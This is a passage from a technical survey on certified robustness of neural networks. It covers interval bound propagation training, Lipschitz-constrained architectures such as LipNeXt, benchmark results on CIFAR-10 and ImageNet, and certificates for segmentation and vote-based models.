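A developer can also train a network to have fewer unstable ReLUs, which slow the verifier down. In 2018, Kai Xiao and others added a penalty for them to the training loss. For a unit whose input has lower bound l and upper bound u, the penalty is −tanh(1 + lu). If both bounds have the same sign, lu is positive and the penalty is close to −1. With bounds of −1 and 3, it is 0.96. Sparse weights had already made some previously intractable problems solvable, and adding the penalty made verification another 4 to 13 times faster.

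IBP training also reduces the number of unstable units, without a separate penalty. On handwritten digits with an l-infinity limit of 0.1, *CTBENCH* found about a third as many unstable units in an IBP-trained network as in one trained with an advanced adversarial method.

A unit that is always off is stable and has an interval of zero width, but it does nothing for classification. The measurements in *CTBENCH* suggest that such dead units may not fully explain the low clean accuracy of IBP-trained networks. At the limit of 0.1, two newer training methods switched off more units than IBP and still had higher clean and certified accuracy. At 0.3, they kept more units active than IBP did. On CIFAR-10, however, no certified method kept more units active at the larger radius.

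### Small boxes and mixed losses

Full IBP training greatly reduces accuracy because it penalizes the network for errors in the bound as well as for real weaknesses. The attack loss from adversarial training can be too low, since the search may miss the worst attack. Recent methods use a loss between the two.

SABR computes intervals over only a small part of the attacker's region. It runs an attack to find an adversarial point, then places a small box around that point, inside the full region, and applies IBP to the box. If the full region has a radius ε of 8/255 and the box has a tenth of that radius, the intervals start with a radius of 0.8/255. When ε is 2/255, SABR also shrinks the intervals at each ReLU.

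MTL-IBP simply adds the two losses:

L = (1 − α) × attack loss + α × IBP loss.

This α is a fixed weight, unrelated to the slopes in alpha-beta-CROWN. It can be very small because the IBP loss is often very large. With an attack loss of 0.5, an IBP loss of 20 and α = 0.01, the total is 0.695, and the IBP term still makes up more than a quarter of it.

Neither of these losses is an upper bound on the damage an attack can do. The certificates are still valid because the verifier computes them from the finished weights, without using the training loss. But certifying the network now requires a stronger verifier. For the original MTL-IBP network at 2/255, linear bounds alone certified 51.4% of test images, and splitting into cases raised this to 63.2%. At 8/255, splitting raised it only from 34.6% to 35.4%.

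*CTBENCH* reran all the main training methods on the same seven-layer convolutional network design, tuning each one. The table gives its CIFAR-10 results, with two networks per row, one for each attack size. CROWN-IBP uses intervals inside the network and linear bounds for the final scores. "Under attack" is the share of images for which no attack succeeded.

| Training | Clean, 2/255 | Under attack | Certified | Clean, 8/255 | Under attack | Certified |
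|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 88.7% | 72.4% | about 0% | 78.7% | 35.9% | about 0% |
| IBP | 67.5% | 56.1% | 56.0% | 48.5% | 35.5% | 35.3% |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.6% | 57.3% | 57.1% | 48.3% | 32.8% | 32.6% |
| SABR | 77.9% | 65.6% | 63.6% | 52.7% | 36.1% | 35.3% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8% | 67.7% | 64.4% | 54.3% | 36.0% | 35.4% |

The same network design reached a clean accuracy of 91.3% with ordinary training. MTL-IBP's clean accuracy is about 12 points lower at an attack size of 2/255 and 37 points lower at 8/255. Most of the loss in certified accuracy comes from what the networks have learned. Certified accuracy is close to accuracy under attack, so a better verifier could add only 3.3 points for MTL-IBP at 2/255 and less than one at 8/255.

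At 8/255, certified training produces networks that are only slightly less robust than those from the standard adversarial training in the table. A network trained with a more advanced adversarial method in the same study classified 42.5% of images correctly under attack, so this network design can be more robust than any certified method has made it.

### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

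Training with a tighter bound often gives worse results, which researchers call the paradox of certified training. This is surprising because a tighter bound penalizes the network less for weaknesses that it doesn't have. In the table, CROWN-IBP has lower certified accuracy than plain IBP at 8/255, despite its tighter bounds. Methods that use linear bounds throughout the network have generally done worse still.

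Jovanović and others attributed the paradox to two properties of tighter bounds, discontinuity and sensitivity. The lower line for an unstable ReLU is an example of discontinuity. A common rule gives the line a slope of 1 if the input interval extends further above zero than below it, and a slope of 0 otherwise. For inputs between −1 and 1.01, the slope is 1 and the lower bound on the output is −1. For inputs between −1 and 0.99, the slope is 0 and the lower bound is 0. The interval bound is 0 in both cases. A tiny change in the weights thus makes the tighter bound jump, and the gradient doesn't reflect the jump. Sensitivity means that small changes in the weights change the bound a lot, which also makes the gradient a poor guide.

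Another explanation is that each loss favors a different kind of network. A linear bound gives the correct value of zero for the two copies of ReLU(x + 1), so training on it creates no pressure to remove them, whereas the interval loss penalizes them until they are gone. Earlier work by Mao and others, cited in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026), supports this. Training with intervals made a network's intervals close to exact, but training with other bounds did not.

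But a network can have high certified accuracy even with loose intervals. At 2/255, *CTBENCH* found that the networks with the highest certified accuracy had the loosest intervals, so certifying them required a stronger verifier. At 8/255 the pattern was much less clear, and training less strongly for tight intervals could lower certified accuracy.

The paradox also depends on tuning. CROWN-IBP can switch gradually from its linear bounds to plain intervals during training. When Kaulen and colleagues used an optimizer to set how far it switched, the tuned version kept much of the linear bound at 2/255 and almost none at 8/255. At 2/255, the tuned CROWN-IBP network certified 60.9% of images with a clean accuracy of 76.3%, compared with 56.0% and 69.2% for tuned IBP. Tighter bounds can therefore help when the attack is small. With a large attack, many more units are unstable, so the bound can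 jump in more places.

### What intervals cannot certify

Intervals lose precision when positive and negative contributions cancel. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) gives an exact condition for when a chain of linear steps avoids this loss. For two layers without a ReLU between them, the intervals are exact if |W₂||W₁| equals |W₂W₁|. The example with two copies of x + 1 fails this condition because |W₂||W₁| is 2 and |W₂W₁| is 0.

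Nonnegative weights always meet this condition. But a ReLU network with only nonnegative weights can compute only functions that never fall when an input rises, which is far too restrictive for classifying photographs. A useful network needs some cancellation, and the question is how much it can have before interval bounds become too loose to verify it.

In 2020, Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved that for every continuous function and every tolerance, some ReLU network approximates the function and has interval bounds that match the function's true range within that tolerance. So in principle, intervals can certify a robust classifier for any task that has one. In 2021, the same three researchers proved that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a valid robustness requirement that intervals cannot prove. The results are compatible because the first allows a new and possibly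 enormous network for each tolerance, while the second concerns a fixed network and a requirement chosen for that network.

The second paper also has a stronger result for networks with a single hidden layer. If points are 2 apart, attacks shorter than 1 cannot make them overlap. Yet for any attack size below 1, there is a finite set of such points that no one-hidden-layer network can classify with an interval proof. Some tasks therefore require more than one hidden layer, although each extra layer can also widen the intervals.

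These theorems are about which networks exist. Training might never find the good ones, so the theorems don't explain how much accuracy certified training loses on CIFAR-10.

### Learning from an adversarially trained network

Adversarially trained networks keep much of their clean accuracy but resist verification, so it makes sense to use one as a teacher. Melis and colleagues first train a teacher adversarially and then train a second network of the same design, the student, with the loss

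L = (1 − α) × KL(teacher on x, student on x′) + α × IBP loss.

Here x′ is an attacked version of the image x, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's class probabilities are from the teacher's. The student learns to give the attacked image the same probabilities that the teacher gives the clean one. The loss is the same as MTL-IBP's except that the teacher's probabilities replace the true label in the attack term. The only added computation is one run of the teacher per training image.

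The usual attack loss gives the true label a target probability of 100%, so a larger margin always lowers the loss. If the teacher instead gives the correct class 90% and a rival 10%, the student's best margin between them is log 9, or about 2.2. Melis and colleagues suggest that a finite target makes the loss smoother.

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the teacher had a clean accuracy of 88.7% and no certificates. The student had a clean accuracy of 79.2% and certified 65.1% of images. At 8/255, the student had a clean accuracy of 53.7% and certified 35.8% of images.

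CC-DIST, the method in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, instead trains the student to imitate the teacher's internal features. Using the same teacher and settings for both methods, Melis and colleagues measured a certified accuracy at 2/255 of 65.2% for their method and 59.8% for CC-DIST, but they had chosen those settings for their own method. CC-DIST's published results are 64.6% certified accuracy and 81.6% clean accuracy, so most of the 5.4-point difference may come from tuning and the choice of teacher.

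### How much of the progress is tuning

Kaulen and colleagues argue that the whole field has this problem. Every certified training method can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy, but most papers report only one such trade-off, often chosen by hand. Two methods may then appear different only because their developers preferred different trade-offs. *CTBENCH* had already shown that careful tuning shrinks the advantage of newer methods over IBP, but it tuned for certified accuracy alone.

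Kaulen and colleagues looked for the full curve, or Pareto front, which consists of the networks for which no other network is at least as good on both measures and better on one. They gave each method 300 training runs on each task and used an optimizer to set the learning rate, the schedule, the attack settings and the weights of the losses. The optimizer estimated certified accuracy with bounds that were quick to compute, and alpha-beta-CROWN then checked a selection of the best networks.

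At an attack size of 2/255, SABR gave the best clean accuracy and MTL-IBP the best certified accuracy, by a small margin. At 8/255, all four methods contributed to the combined front, including plain IBP from 2018, so newer losses have brought little progress there.

The next table shows examples from these curves together with later results. Ladner and colleagues describe the last two networks, which Kaulen contributed to the competition.

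| Training | Source | Clean, 2/255 | Certified | Clean, 8/255 | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | Kaulen and colleagues | 69.2% | 56.0% | 51.0% | 35.4% |
| CROWN-IBP | Kaulen and colleagues | 76.3% | 60.9% | 52.5% | 34.4% |
| SABR | Kaulen and colleagues | 80.2% | 64.4% | 56.1% | 34.3% |
| MTL-IBP | Kaulen and colleagues | 79.9% | 64.5% | 54.2% | 35.3% |
| CC-DIST | published result, listed by Melis and colleagues | 81.6% | 64.6% | 55.1% | 35.5% |
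| Adversarial distillation | Melis and colleagues | 79.2% | 65.1% | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| MTL-IBP | Ladner and colleagues | 83.5% | 66.0% | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| MTL-IBP, wider network | Ladner and colleagues | 85.4% | 60.3% | 57.7% | 34.6% |

Many of these differences are too small to rank the methods. When Kaulen and colleagues repeated training with three random seeds, the standard deviation was up to 0.5 points. Adversarial distillation leads the retuned MTL-IBP by about that much at both attack sizes. The competition's MTL-IBP network of standard width has a clearer lead at 2/255, particularly in clean accuracy. The wider one has the highest clean accuracy in the table but the second-lowest certified accuracy, above only the network trained with plain IBP. At 8/255, an architecture with a built-in Lipschitz bound has reached 40.4% certified accuracy, well above every network in the table.

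Researchers also commonly choose the settings on the test images, so published figures probably overstate how well these networks do on new images. Kaulen and colleagues call this practice "clearly problematic" but followed it so that others could compare results. They then repeated the CIFAR-10 search with a fifth of the training images set aside for tuning. At 2/255, every curve was strictly worse than the one tuned on the test set, though part of the drop may come from training on fewer images.

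The time limit for verification also affects the comparison. For the wider MTL-IBP network at 2/255, alpha-beta-CROWN ran out of time on 14.3% of the test images, even with 1,000 seconds for each. The true share of correct and stable answers therefore lies between 60.3% and 74.6%, compared with between 66.0% and 72.6% for the narrower network. The wider network could be more robust, but nobody has proved it. In the competition, the winner solved 38 of 60 problems drawn from these and similar networks. The problems were deliberately chosen to include hard ones.

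Longer time limits add many hours of computation for little improvement in the figures. Kaulen and colleagues took 1,311 hours to check the selected MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, and 208 hours with a limit of 100 seconds. Both limits gave the same Pareto front. They recommend designing networks that are quick to verify instead of spending more time to certify a few extra images.

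### Networks that read long sequences

A recurrent network processes its input one piece, or token, at a time and keeps a summary, called its state, of the input so far. State-space models, such as the Mamba family of language models, work similarly. An attacker may alter a very long text, and most verifiers for these models slow down as the text grows. Verifying with intervals takes only a fixed amount of computation per token, but the errors could build up without limit.

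Xie and Alanwar show that this depends on how the model updates its state. In Mamba and a simpler model called minGRU, each part of the state follows

h_t = a_t h_(t−1) + u_t,

where a_t is between 0 and 1 and u_t comes from the current token. Nothing cancels between steps, so the recurrence itself adds no error to the intervals for a_t and u_t. If a_t is always 0.9 and the attacker can change each u_t by 0.01, the radius of the state levels off at 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1, however long the text is.

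Intervals can fail badly if the update rotates the state. In one of their examples, two state values pass through the matrix

0.6 × (1, 1; −1, 1)

at every step. This shrinks the state's length by about 15% each time, so changes of size ε to the input can never move the state further than 4.7ε. The interval calculation replaces −1 with 1, and its box grows by about 20% per step instead. After 50 tokens its radius is more than 20,000ε. Enclosing the state in a disk avoids the problem, because a disk doesn't grow when it rotates. Xie and Alanwar also construct an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, in which the effect of an attack fades but the interval for the state always grows to a width of at least 0.94, however small the attack.

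Long texts also make training harder. A part of the state with a_t = 0.999 changes so slowly that after 100 tokens its interval has reached only about a tenth of its final width. A certified loss computed on short texts barely reflects the widening that occurs on longer ones. Xie and Alanwar therefore train on a bound that covers any number of repetitions of an altered passage placed before the document.

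On one task, small minGRU-type models trained this way had more than 80% clean accuracy with every random seed. Their certified accuracy with the repeated passage was within a few points of their certified accuracy on the document alone. Mamba models fell below 78% clean accuracy on two of three seeds. On a task that required remembering earlier tokens, the certificates held with little loss of memory only when the researchers limited how long the state could retain information to twice the span the task needed.

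## Building the guarantee into the architecture

A developer can avoid the need for a verifier by building a network whose scores change only slowly as the input changes. A function is 1-Lipschitz under the l2 norm if moving its input by any distance moves its output by at most the same distance. When a classifier's scores have this property, one ordinary run of the network gives both the prediction and a certified radius.

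### From a margin to a radius

Let F(x) be the list of class scores for an image x, and suppose that F is 1-Lipschitz. An attack δ then changes the list by a vector of length at most ‖δ‖₂. To flip the answer, the attacker has to close the gap M between the top score and a rival's. The cheapest way is to lower the top score by M/2 and raise the rival's by M/2, which takes a vector of length √(M²/4 + M²/4) = M/√2. No shorter attack can succeed. If the Lipschitz constant is L instead of 1, the certified radius is

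R = M/(√2 L).

With L = 1 and scores of 2.0 and 0.6, the margin is 1.4 and the radius is 0.99.

An ordinary convolutional network has a Lipschitz constant too, but computing it exactly is NP-hard. A quicker alternative is to multiply the layers' constants. A linear layer's constant is the spectral norm of its weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector.

This product is usually a huge overestimate, because successive layers rarely stretch the same direction. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two values and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they change nothing, so their true constant is 1, but the product is 2 × 2 = 4. Ten such pairs give a product of over a million. The ResNet-110 that Delattre and colleagues examined had a product of about 3 × 10¹², so even a margin of 10 would certify a radius of only about 2 ×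 10⁻¹².

Knowing the exact Lipschitz constant wouldn't help much, because ordinary networks really are sensitive to small changes in their input. Brau and colleagues measured the margin of a ResNet-56 around a CIFAR-10 image and found that it fell from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07. In the same comparison, a 1-Lipschitz classifier had a certified radius of about 0.24.

Szegedy and colleagues suggested an explanation in 2014. They treated a network as a chain of layers, bounded how much each layer could amplify a change in its input, and found that the bounds were very large. Researchers have since tried to keep the bounds small by adding a penalty to the loss, computing the weights from a formula that always keeps the bounds within a set limit, and, most recently, changing the optimizer.

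### Weights that preserve length

The product of the layer constants is exact if every layer preserves the length of every vector. A square matrix W does this when WᵀW = I. Such matrices are called orthogonal, and they rotate or reflect vectors. A chain of orthogonal layers has a constant of exactly 1, however many layers it has.

In 2017, Cisse and others added the penalty (β/2)‖WᵀW − I‖² to the training loss, where the norm is the root of the sum of the squared entries. Training minimizes the penalty and the classification loss together, so the weights end up only close to orthogonal. Small errors can multiply across layers. If each of 50 layers stretches some shared direction by 2%, the network stretches it by a factor of 2.7.

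Later methods compute the weights from free parameters, which ordinary gradient descent can change without restriction. Three formulas give orthogonal matrices:

- The Cayley transform is Q = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹, where A is skew-symmetric, meaning that Aᵀ = −A. For A = (0, 0.5; −0.5, 0), it gives Q = (0.6, −0.8; 0.8, 0.6), a rotation by about 53 degrees. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, note that it cannot produce matrices that reverse a direction exactly.
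- The matrix exponential is exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …, again with a skew-symmetric A. A layer called SOC uses the first 5 terms in training and the first 12 afterwards.
- The block reflector is W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ. It reverses the part of the input that lies along the columns of V and leaves the rest alone. For V = (1, 2)ᵀ, it gives W = (0.6, −0.8; −0.8, −0.6).

Convolutions are harder to make orthogonal. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, its kernel, across the image, and an orthogonal kernel doesn't make the whole operation orthogonal. Cayley and block reflector layers therefore use a Fourier transform, which turns a convolution with wrap-around edges into a separate small matrix for each spatial frequency. They make each matrix orthogonal and then transform the result back.

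Lai, Huang and colleagues introduced the block reflector in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) because the older formulas rely on approximations. Earlier researchers had found that a shortened exponential series can leave a SOC layer slightly above its limit. Lai and colleagues found that another layer, LOT, could lose its orthogonality altogether when initialized with standard random weights. The block reflector needs no repeated approximation. A single block reflector cannot represent every orthogonal matrix, but deep networks built from them did about as well as those with SOC or LOT layers, or better.

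An alternative is to guarantee only that a layer never stretches a vector. *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks* (Prach and Lampert, 2022) does this by taking any matrix P and dividing its i-th column by the square root of Σⱼ|PᵀP|ᵢⱼ. For P = (1, 1; 0, 1), the sums are 2 and 3, and the rescaled matrix is (0.71, 0.58; 0, 0.58). It stretches no vector, but it shrinks some to 41% of their length. If the columns of P are at right angles to each other, the rescaled matrix is exactly orthogonal, and training tends to bring the weights close to this state.

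Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, cause a different problem. The constants of the two paths add up, so a 1-Lipschitz layer with a skip connection has a bound of 2, and 20 of them have a bound of about a million. The CPL layer avoids this by computing

x − (2/‖W‖²) Wᵀ ReLU(Wx + b),

where ‖W‖ is the spectral norm. This whole expression is 1-Lipschitz for any W. In 2023, *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* introduced another solution, LiResNet, whose skip connections bypass only linear layers. The sum x + Wx is then a single linear layer, (I + W)x, with one constant to control. LiResNet brought fast deterministic certificates to ImageNet for the first time.

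### Activations and losses

ReLU never stretches a vector, but it discards information. The inputs (−3, 1) and (−5, 1) both become (0, 1), so a distance of 2 shrinks to zero. Most Lipschitz networks use MaxMin instead, which sorts the values in each pair. It turns the same inputs into (1, −3) and (1, −5), which are still 2 apart.

Anil and others proved in 2019 that networks with constrained weights and sorting activations can approximate any Lipschitz function with a single output. The proof constrains the weights under the l-infinity norm, and Brau and colleagues caution that it doesn't transfer directly to l2 certificates. ReLU networks with skip connections can also approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output. It isn't known whether such results hold for functions with many outputs, such as classifiers with many classes.

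These networks have trouble fitting even their training images. *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023) reports that fitting seems harder for them than generalizing to new images, and proposes a more flexible activation to replace MaxMin.

Training must also produce large margins. A common loss subtracts an offset from the correct class's score before computing the cross-entropy. For a target radius ε, a typical offset is √2ε, so when ε is 36/255, a score of 2.0 for the correct class becomes 1.8. The loss also divides the scores by a temperature. A higher temperature improves certified accuracy at large radii but lowers clean accuracy.

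Lai and colleagues argue that a Lipschitz network cannot give every image a large margin. They measure a family of networks by how well it can fit random labels, and use a known upper limit on this capacity that shrinks in proportion to the Lipschitz constant. A family with little capacity has to leave some margins small. Their logit annealing loss therefore stops rewarding margins that are already large:

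−T(1 − p)^β log p.

Here p is the correct class's probability after the offset and the temperature T. With β = 2, the factor (1 − p)^β is 0.25 for an image at p = 0.5 and 0.0001 for one at p = 0.99, so training concentrates on the less confident prediction. On CIFAR-100, a similar test set with 100 classes, this raised the median certified radius from 0.258 with plain cross-entropy to 0.284.

### What the limit costs

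The usual radius in this literature is 36/255, or about 0.14. It lets an attacker change one colour value by 36 brightness levels, or every value in a 224 × 224 photograph by less than a tenth of a level.

*1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (Prach, Brau and colleagues, 2024) tests seven kinds of layer in the same network design, with 24 hours of training for each on one A100 graphics card. The table shows each layer's best CIFAR-10 result across four network sizes.

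| Layer | How it respects the limit | Certified at 36/255 | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC | matrix exponential | 66.3% | several convolutions per layer, also after training |
| CPL | skip connection with a rescaled correction | 65.2% | two convolutions per layer |
| LOT | V(VᵀV)^(−1/2) | 64.6% | long training; largest network needs over 80 GB |
| SLL | CPL with almost-orthogonal rescaling | 62.8% | two convolutions per layer |
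| AOL | almost-orthogonal rescaling | 61.5% | slower training in large networks |
| BCOP | kernel assembled from orthogonal matrices | 61.5% | long training |
| Cayley | Cayley transform | 61.1% | long training |

Medium-sized networks usually beat the largest ones, which completed fewer passes over the data in 24 hours. After training, AOL and BCOP run as fast as ordinary convolutions. Prach and colleagues recommend CPL overall. It was also clearly the best on larger photographs, scoring 82.4% on a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

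The choice of layer may matter less than the loss. Lai and colleagues turned LiResNet into their own network, BRONet, step by step, and measured the effect of each change on ImageNet. Their loss raised certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 from 35.3% to 36.6%, a different way of shrinking the image inside the network brought it to 37.1%, and block reflector layers brought it to 37.6%.

Transformers are much harder to constrain. Their central layer, attention, compares every pair of tokens and uses the comparisons to weight each token's influence. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves that the standard version has no finite Lipschitz constant under any of the usual norms. For example, suppose three tokens are the single numbers 0, s and −s, and all the layer's weights are 1. If the first token moves slightly, its output moves (1 + 2s²)/3 times as far. This factor is 67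 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100.

Researchers have tried comparing tokens by squared distance or by the angle between them. Squared distance gives a bound that worsens as the input gets longer. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks. Theoretical work on the problem continues, for instance in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026).

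### LipNeXt: orthogonal updates and spatial shifts

Transformers owe part of their success to the design around the attention layer, and other researchers had shown that much simpler operations can take attention's place. *LipNeXt* applies this idea to certification. It also removes the formulas that earlier networks had to evaluate at every training step. Its weight matrices start out orthogonal, and the optimizer only ever rotates them:

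1. Compute the gradient G of the loss with respect to the weight matrix W.
2. Form the skew-symmetric matrix A = (WᵀG − GᵀW)/2, which keeps only the part of the gradient that rotates W.
3. Replace W with W exp(−ηA), where η is the learning rate.

The exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix is orthogonal, and so is the product of two orthogonal matrices. The new W is therefore orthogonal too.

Computing the exponential exactly would be slow, but large networks train with small updates, for which a few terms of the series are enough. When the Frobenius norm of the update A is below 0.05, the optimizer uses only I + A + A²/2. The shortened series can stretch a vector by about two parts in ten million. This error would add up over many steps, so the optimizer replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one at the end of each epoch. Every few steps, it also goes back to an earlier matrix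 and applies only half of the rotation accumulated since then, which steadies training. Leaving out either measure lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about a percentage point.

These matrices mix the channels, the values that the network stores at each position in the image, but they don't combine neighbouring positions. Convolutions normally do that, but Brau and colleagues know of no comparable optimizer that works directly on convolution kernels. LipNeXt instead shifts a quarter of the channels by one position, split equally between up, down, left and right, and leaves the rest in place.

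A theorem motivates this choice. On an image with wrap-around edges, a convolution of a single channel preserves all lengths only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1, so it can only shift the image and possibly flip its sign. For example, the kernel (0.6, 0.8) preserves the length of a single bright pixel, because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. But it turns two neighbouring pixels of brightness 1 into (0.6, 1.4, 0.8), which increases the length from 1.41 to 1.72.

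The theorem holds only if the kernel is small compared with the image, a condition the paper omits. On a ring of four pixels, for example, the kernel (½, ½, ½, −½) preserves every length but isn't a shift. LipNeXt's certificates don't depend on this condition, since they require only that shifts preserve length, which is always true.

Each block of the network computes

σ(M Rᵀ S(R(X + p)) + b),

where S is the shift and M and R are orthogonal matrices. R changes which combinations of channels move. The learned values p differ from position to position, so the network can tell where in the image a feature lies. Adding p or b moves all inputs equally and leaves the distances between them unchanged. The activation σ takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels.

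Shifting a quarter of the channels raised certified accuracy at 36/255 on CIFAR-10 from 53.6% to 73.2%, while shifting all of them raised it only to 67.4%. The researchers suspect that shifting every channel destroys information about position.

The simple operations also run well on current hardware. LipNeXt trains with 16-bit numbers, whereas BRONet's Fourier transforms need complex numbers at higher precision. On eight H100 graphics cards, an epoch on ImageNet took 8.9 minutes for a LipNeXt with a billion parameters and 10.5 minutes for BRONet with 86 million.

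### How far the results scale

The next table gives CIFAR-10 results with and without four million additional training images from a diffusion model. CIFAR-10 itself has 50,000 training images.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 million | no | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
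| BRONet | 68 million | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | no | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Without generated images, the larger LipNeXt is better at 36/255 but worse at the two larger radii, a sign of overfitting. Generated images raise BRONet's certified accuracy at 36/255 by almost 8 points, far more than switching from BRONet to a LipNeXt of similar size does. But they apparently help less than real images would. Brau and colleagues cite Prach and Lampert's measurement that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% certified accuracy. At that rate, the four million generated images, which amount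 to more than six doublings, would have added far more than 8 points.

LipNeXt trained separate ImageNet networks for radius 36/255 and radius 1, each with a maximum training radius of 1.5 times its test radius.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean, trained for 36/255 | Certified at 36/255 | Clean, trained for 1 | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | no | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
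| BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3% | 37.6% | – | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3% | 40.7% | – | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 55.9% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The 57.0% clean accuracy and the 22.4% certified accuracy at radius 1 come from different networks, and a user who wants the larger radius has to accept 41.0% clean accuracy. At 36/255, the largest LipNeXt certifies half a point more than BRONet with generated images, although it has 23 times as many parameters. Its clean accuracy is 4.7 points higher. Generated images might have widened the gap, but the team didn't report an ImageNet run with them.

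To study network size, the team trained on 400 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and measured certified accuracy at radius 1. In 32-layer networks, this accuracy rose from 22.9% at a width of 1,024 channels to 26.2% at 2,048 and 30.0% at 4,096. Each doubling of the width quadrupled the number of parameters and added between three and four points, with no sign of levelling off.

Extra depth helped less. At a width of 2,048, certified accuracy was 24.7% with 16 layers, 26.2% with 32, 26.9% with 64 and 26.8% with 128. Among networks with a billion parameters, it was 29.2% with 16 layers, 30.0% with 32, 29.6% with 64 and 28.9% with 128. These small differences are not reliable, because the 128-layer network is the same in both comparisons but scored 26.8% in one and 28.9% in the other.

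LipNeXt is the newest classifier in Brau and colleagues' tutorial of October 2026. *LiST* (July 2026) changes the Lipschitz constant during training instead of fixing it at 1, as is usual. It multiplies each of 18 layers by the same factor σ, so σ = 1.1 gives the whole network a constant of 1.1¹⁸, or about 5.6. Multiplying all the scores by 5.6 would leave the certified radii unchanged, since the margin and the constant would grow together. But the loss depends on the margin alone, so changing the constant changes which images training concentrates on. Training is long, at about 2,200 epochs on CIFAR-10.

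### Certificates for every pixel

In semantic segmentation, a network assigns every pixel a class, such as road or pavement. Each pixel has its own margin and therefore its own certified radius. An attacker with a budget of ε could in principle flip any pixel whose radius is below ε, but not necessarily all such pixels at once.

Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, use the fact that the Lipschitz limit applies to the scores of all pixels together. An attack of size ε can flip a set of pixels with radii R₁, R₂, … only if R₁² + R₂² + … ≤ ε². They sort the pixels by radius and add up the squares, smallest first, for as long as the total stays within ε². The number of pixels counted is the most that the attack could flip. If every pixel has a radius of 0.02 and ε is 0.1, each flip adds 0.0004 to a total that cannot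 exceed 0.01, so at most 25 pixels can change. The same sum gives the smallest attack that could flip a chosen share of the pixels.

On street scenes of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, the constrained network certified that at least 81.8% of pixels stay correct under any attack of length 0.1, taking about 0.1 seconds per image. A randomized smoothing method took about 60 seconds and certified 53.5% of pixels with 60 noisy copies and 83.1% with 80. For attacks of length 0.17, smoothing with 120 copies certified 84.8%, compared with 77.3% for the constrained network. The smoothing results come from only 100 images and a different, unconstrained network.

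The guarantee can still be too weak for the task. Massena and colleagues trained a network to mark polyps in images from inside the bowel. For attacks of length 0.1, they could prove only that it misses at most 61.2% of the polyp pixels. The bound is pessimistic because it covers every change in the scores up to the permitted length, including changes that no altered image could cause. In tests on pet photographs, the gap between the certified bound and the damage from real attacks widened as the attacks grew.

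Object detectors, which draw boxes around objects in an image, can use the same layers. *LipSSD* (2026) replaces every convolutional block in an established detector with a 1-Lipschitz one. It keeps all of each layer's stretching factors close to 1, instead of limiting only the largest, because small factors would weaken the gradients during training. The main orthogonalization method doesn't support kernels with gaps between their weights, so the one layer that uses such a kernel needs a separate construction.

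## Using the certificate's formula to decide what to change in the model

Lipschitz networks came from reading a formula. The certified radius is the margin divided by the Lipschitz constant, so researchers fixed the constant and trained for large margins. The penalty on unstable ReLUs has a similar origin, since those units determine how many cases a verifier may have to check. A designer can treat other certificates in the same way:

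1. Write down the condition that an input has to meet to get a certificate.
2. Find the terms in it that depend on the architecture, the training or the preprocessing.
3. Change the model to improve one of these terms.
4. Measure certified and clean accuracy again, because a change that improves one term often makes another worse.

With Gaussian smoothing, step 2 finds only the noise level and the vote shares, and Cohen and colleagues' radius is already the largest that these can guarantee. Gray-box certificates give the designer more to change, because they also depend on how the model processes its input.

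Many certificates for graphs and image patches rest on one comparison. Suppose a system takes a vote over many altered copies of the input, and an attack can affect at most a share Δ of the votes. In the worst case, the attacker takes all of these votes from the winning class and gives them to the runner-up, which shrinks the lead by 2Δ. The answer is therefore safe if

pA − pB > 2Δ,

where pA and pB are the vote shares of the top two classes. Since a lead can't exceed 100%, nothing can be certified once Δ reaches 0.5. The designer can train for a larger lead or change the model so that an attacker reaches fewer votes.

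### Paths through a graph

A graph neural network classifies a node by passing messages along the links. In each layer, every node combines its features with those of its neighbours, so after two layers a prediction depends on all nodes up to two links away. An attacker who controls one of those nodes can send false messages by rewriting all its features.

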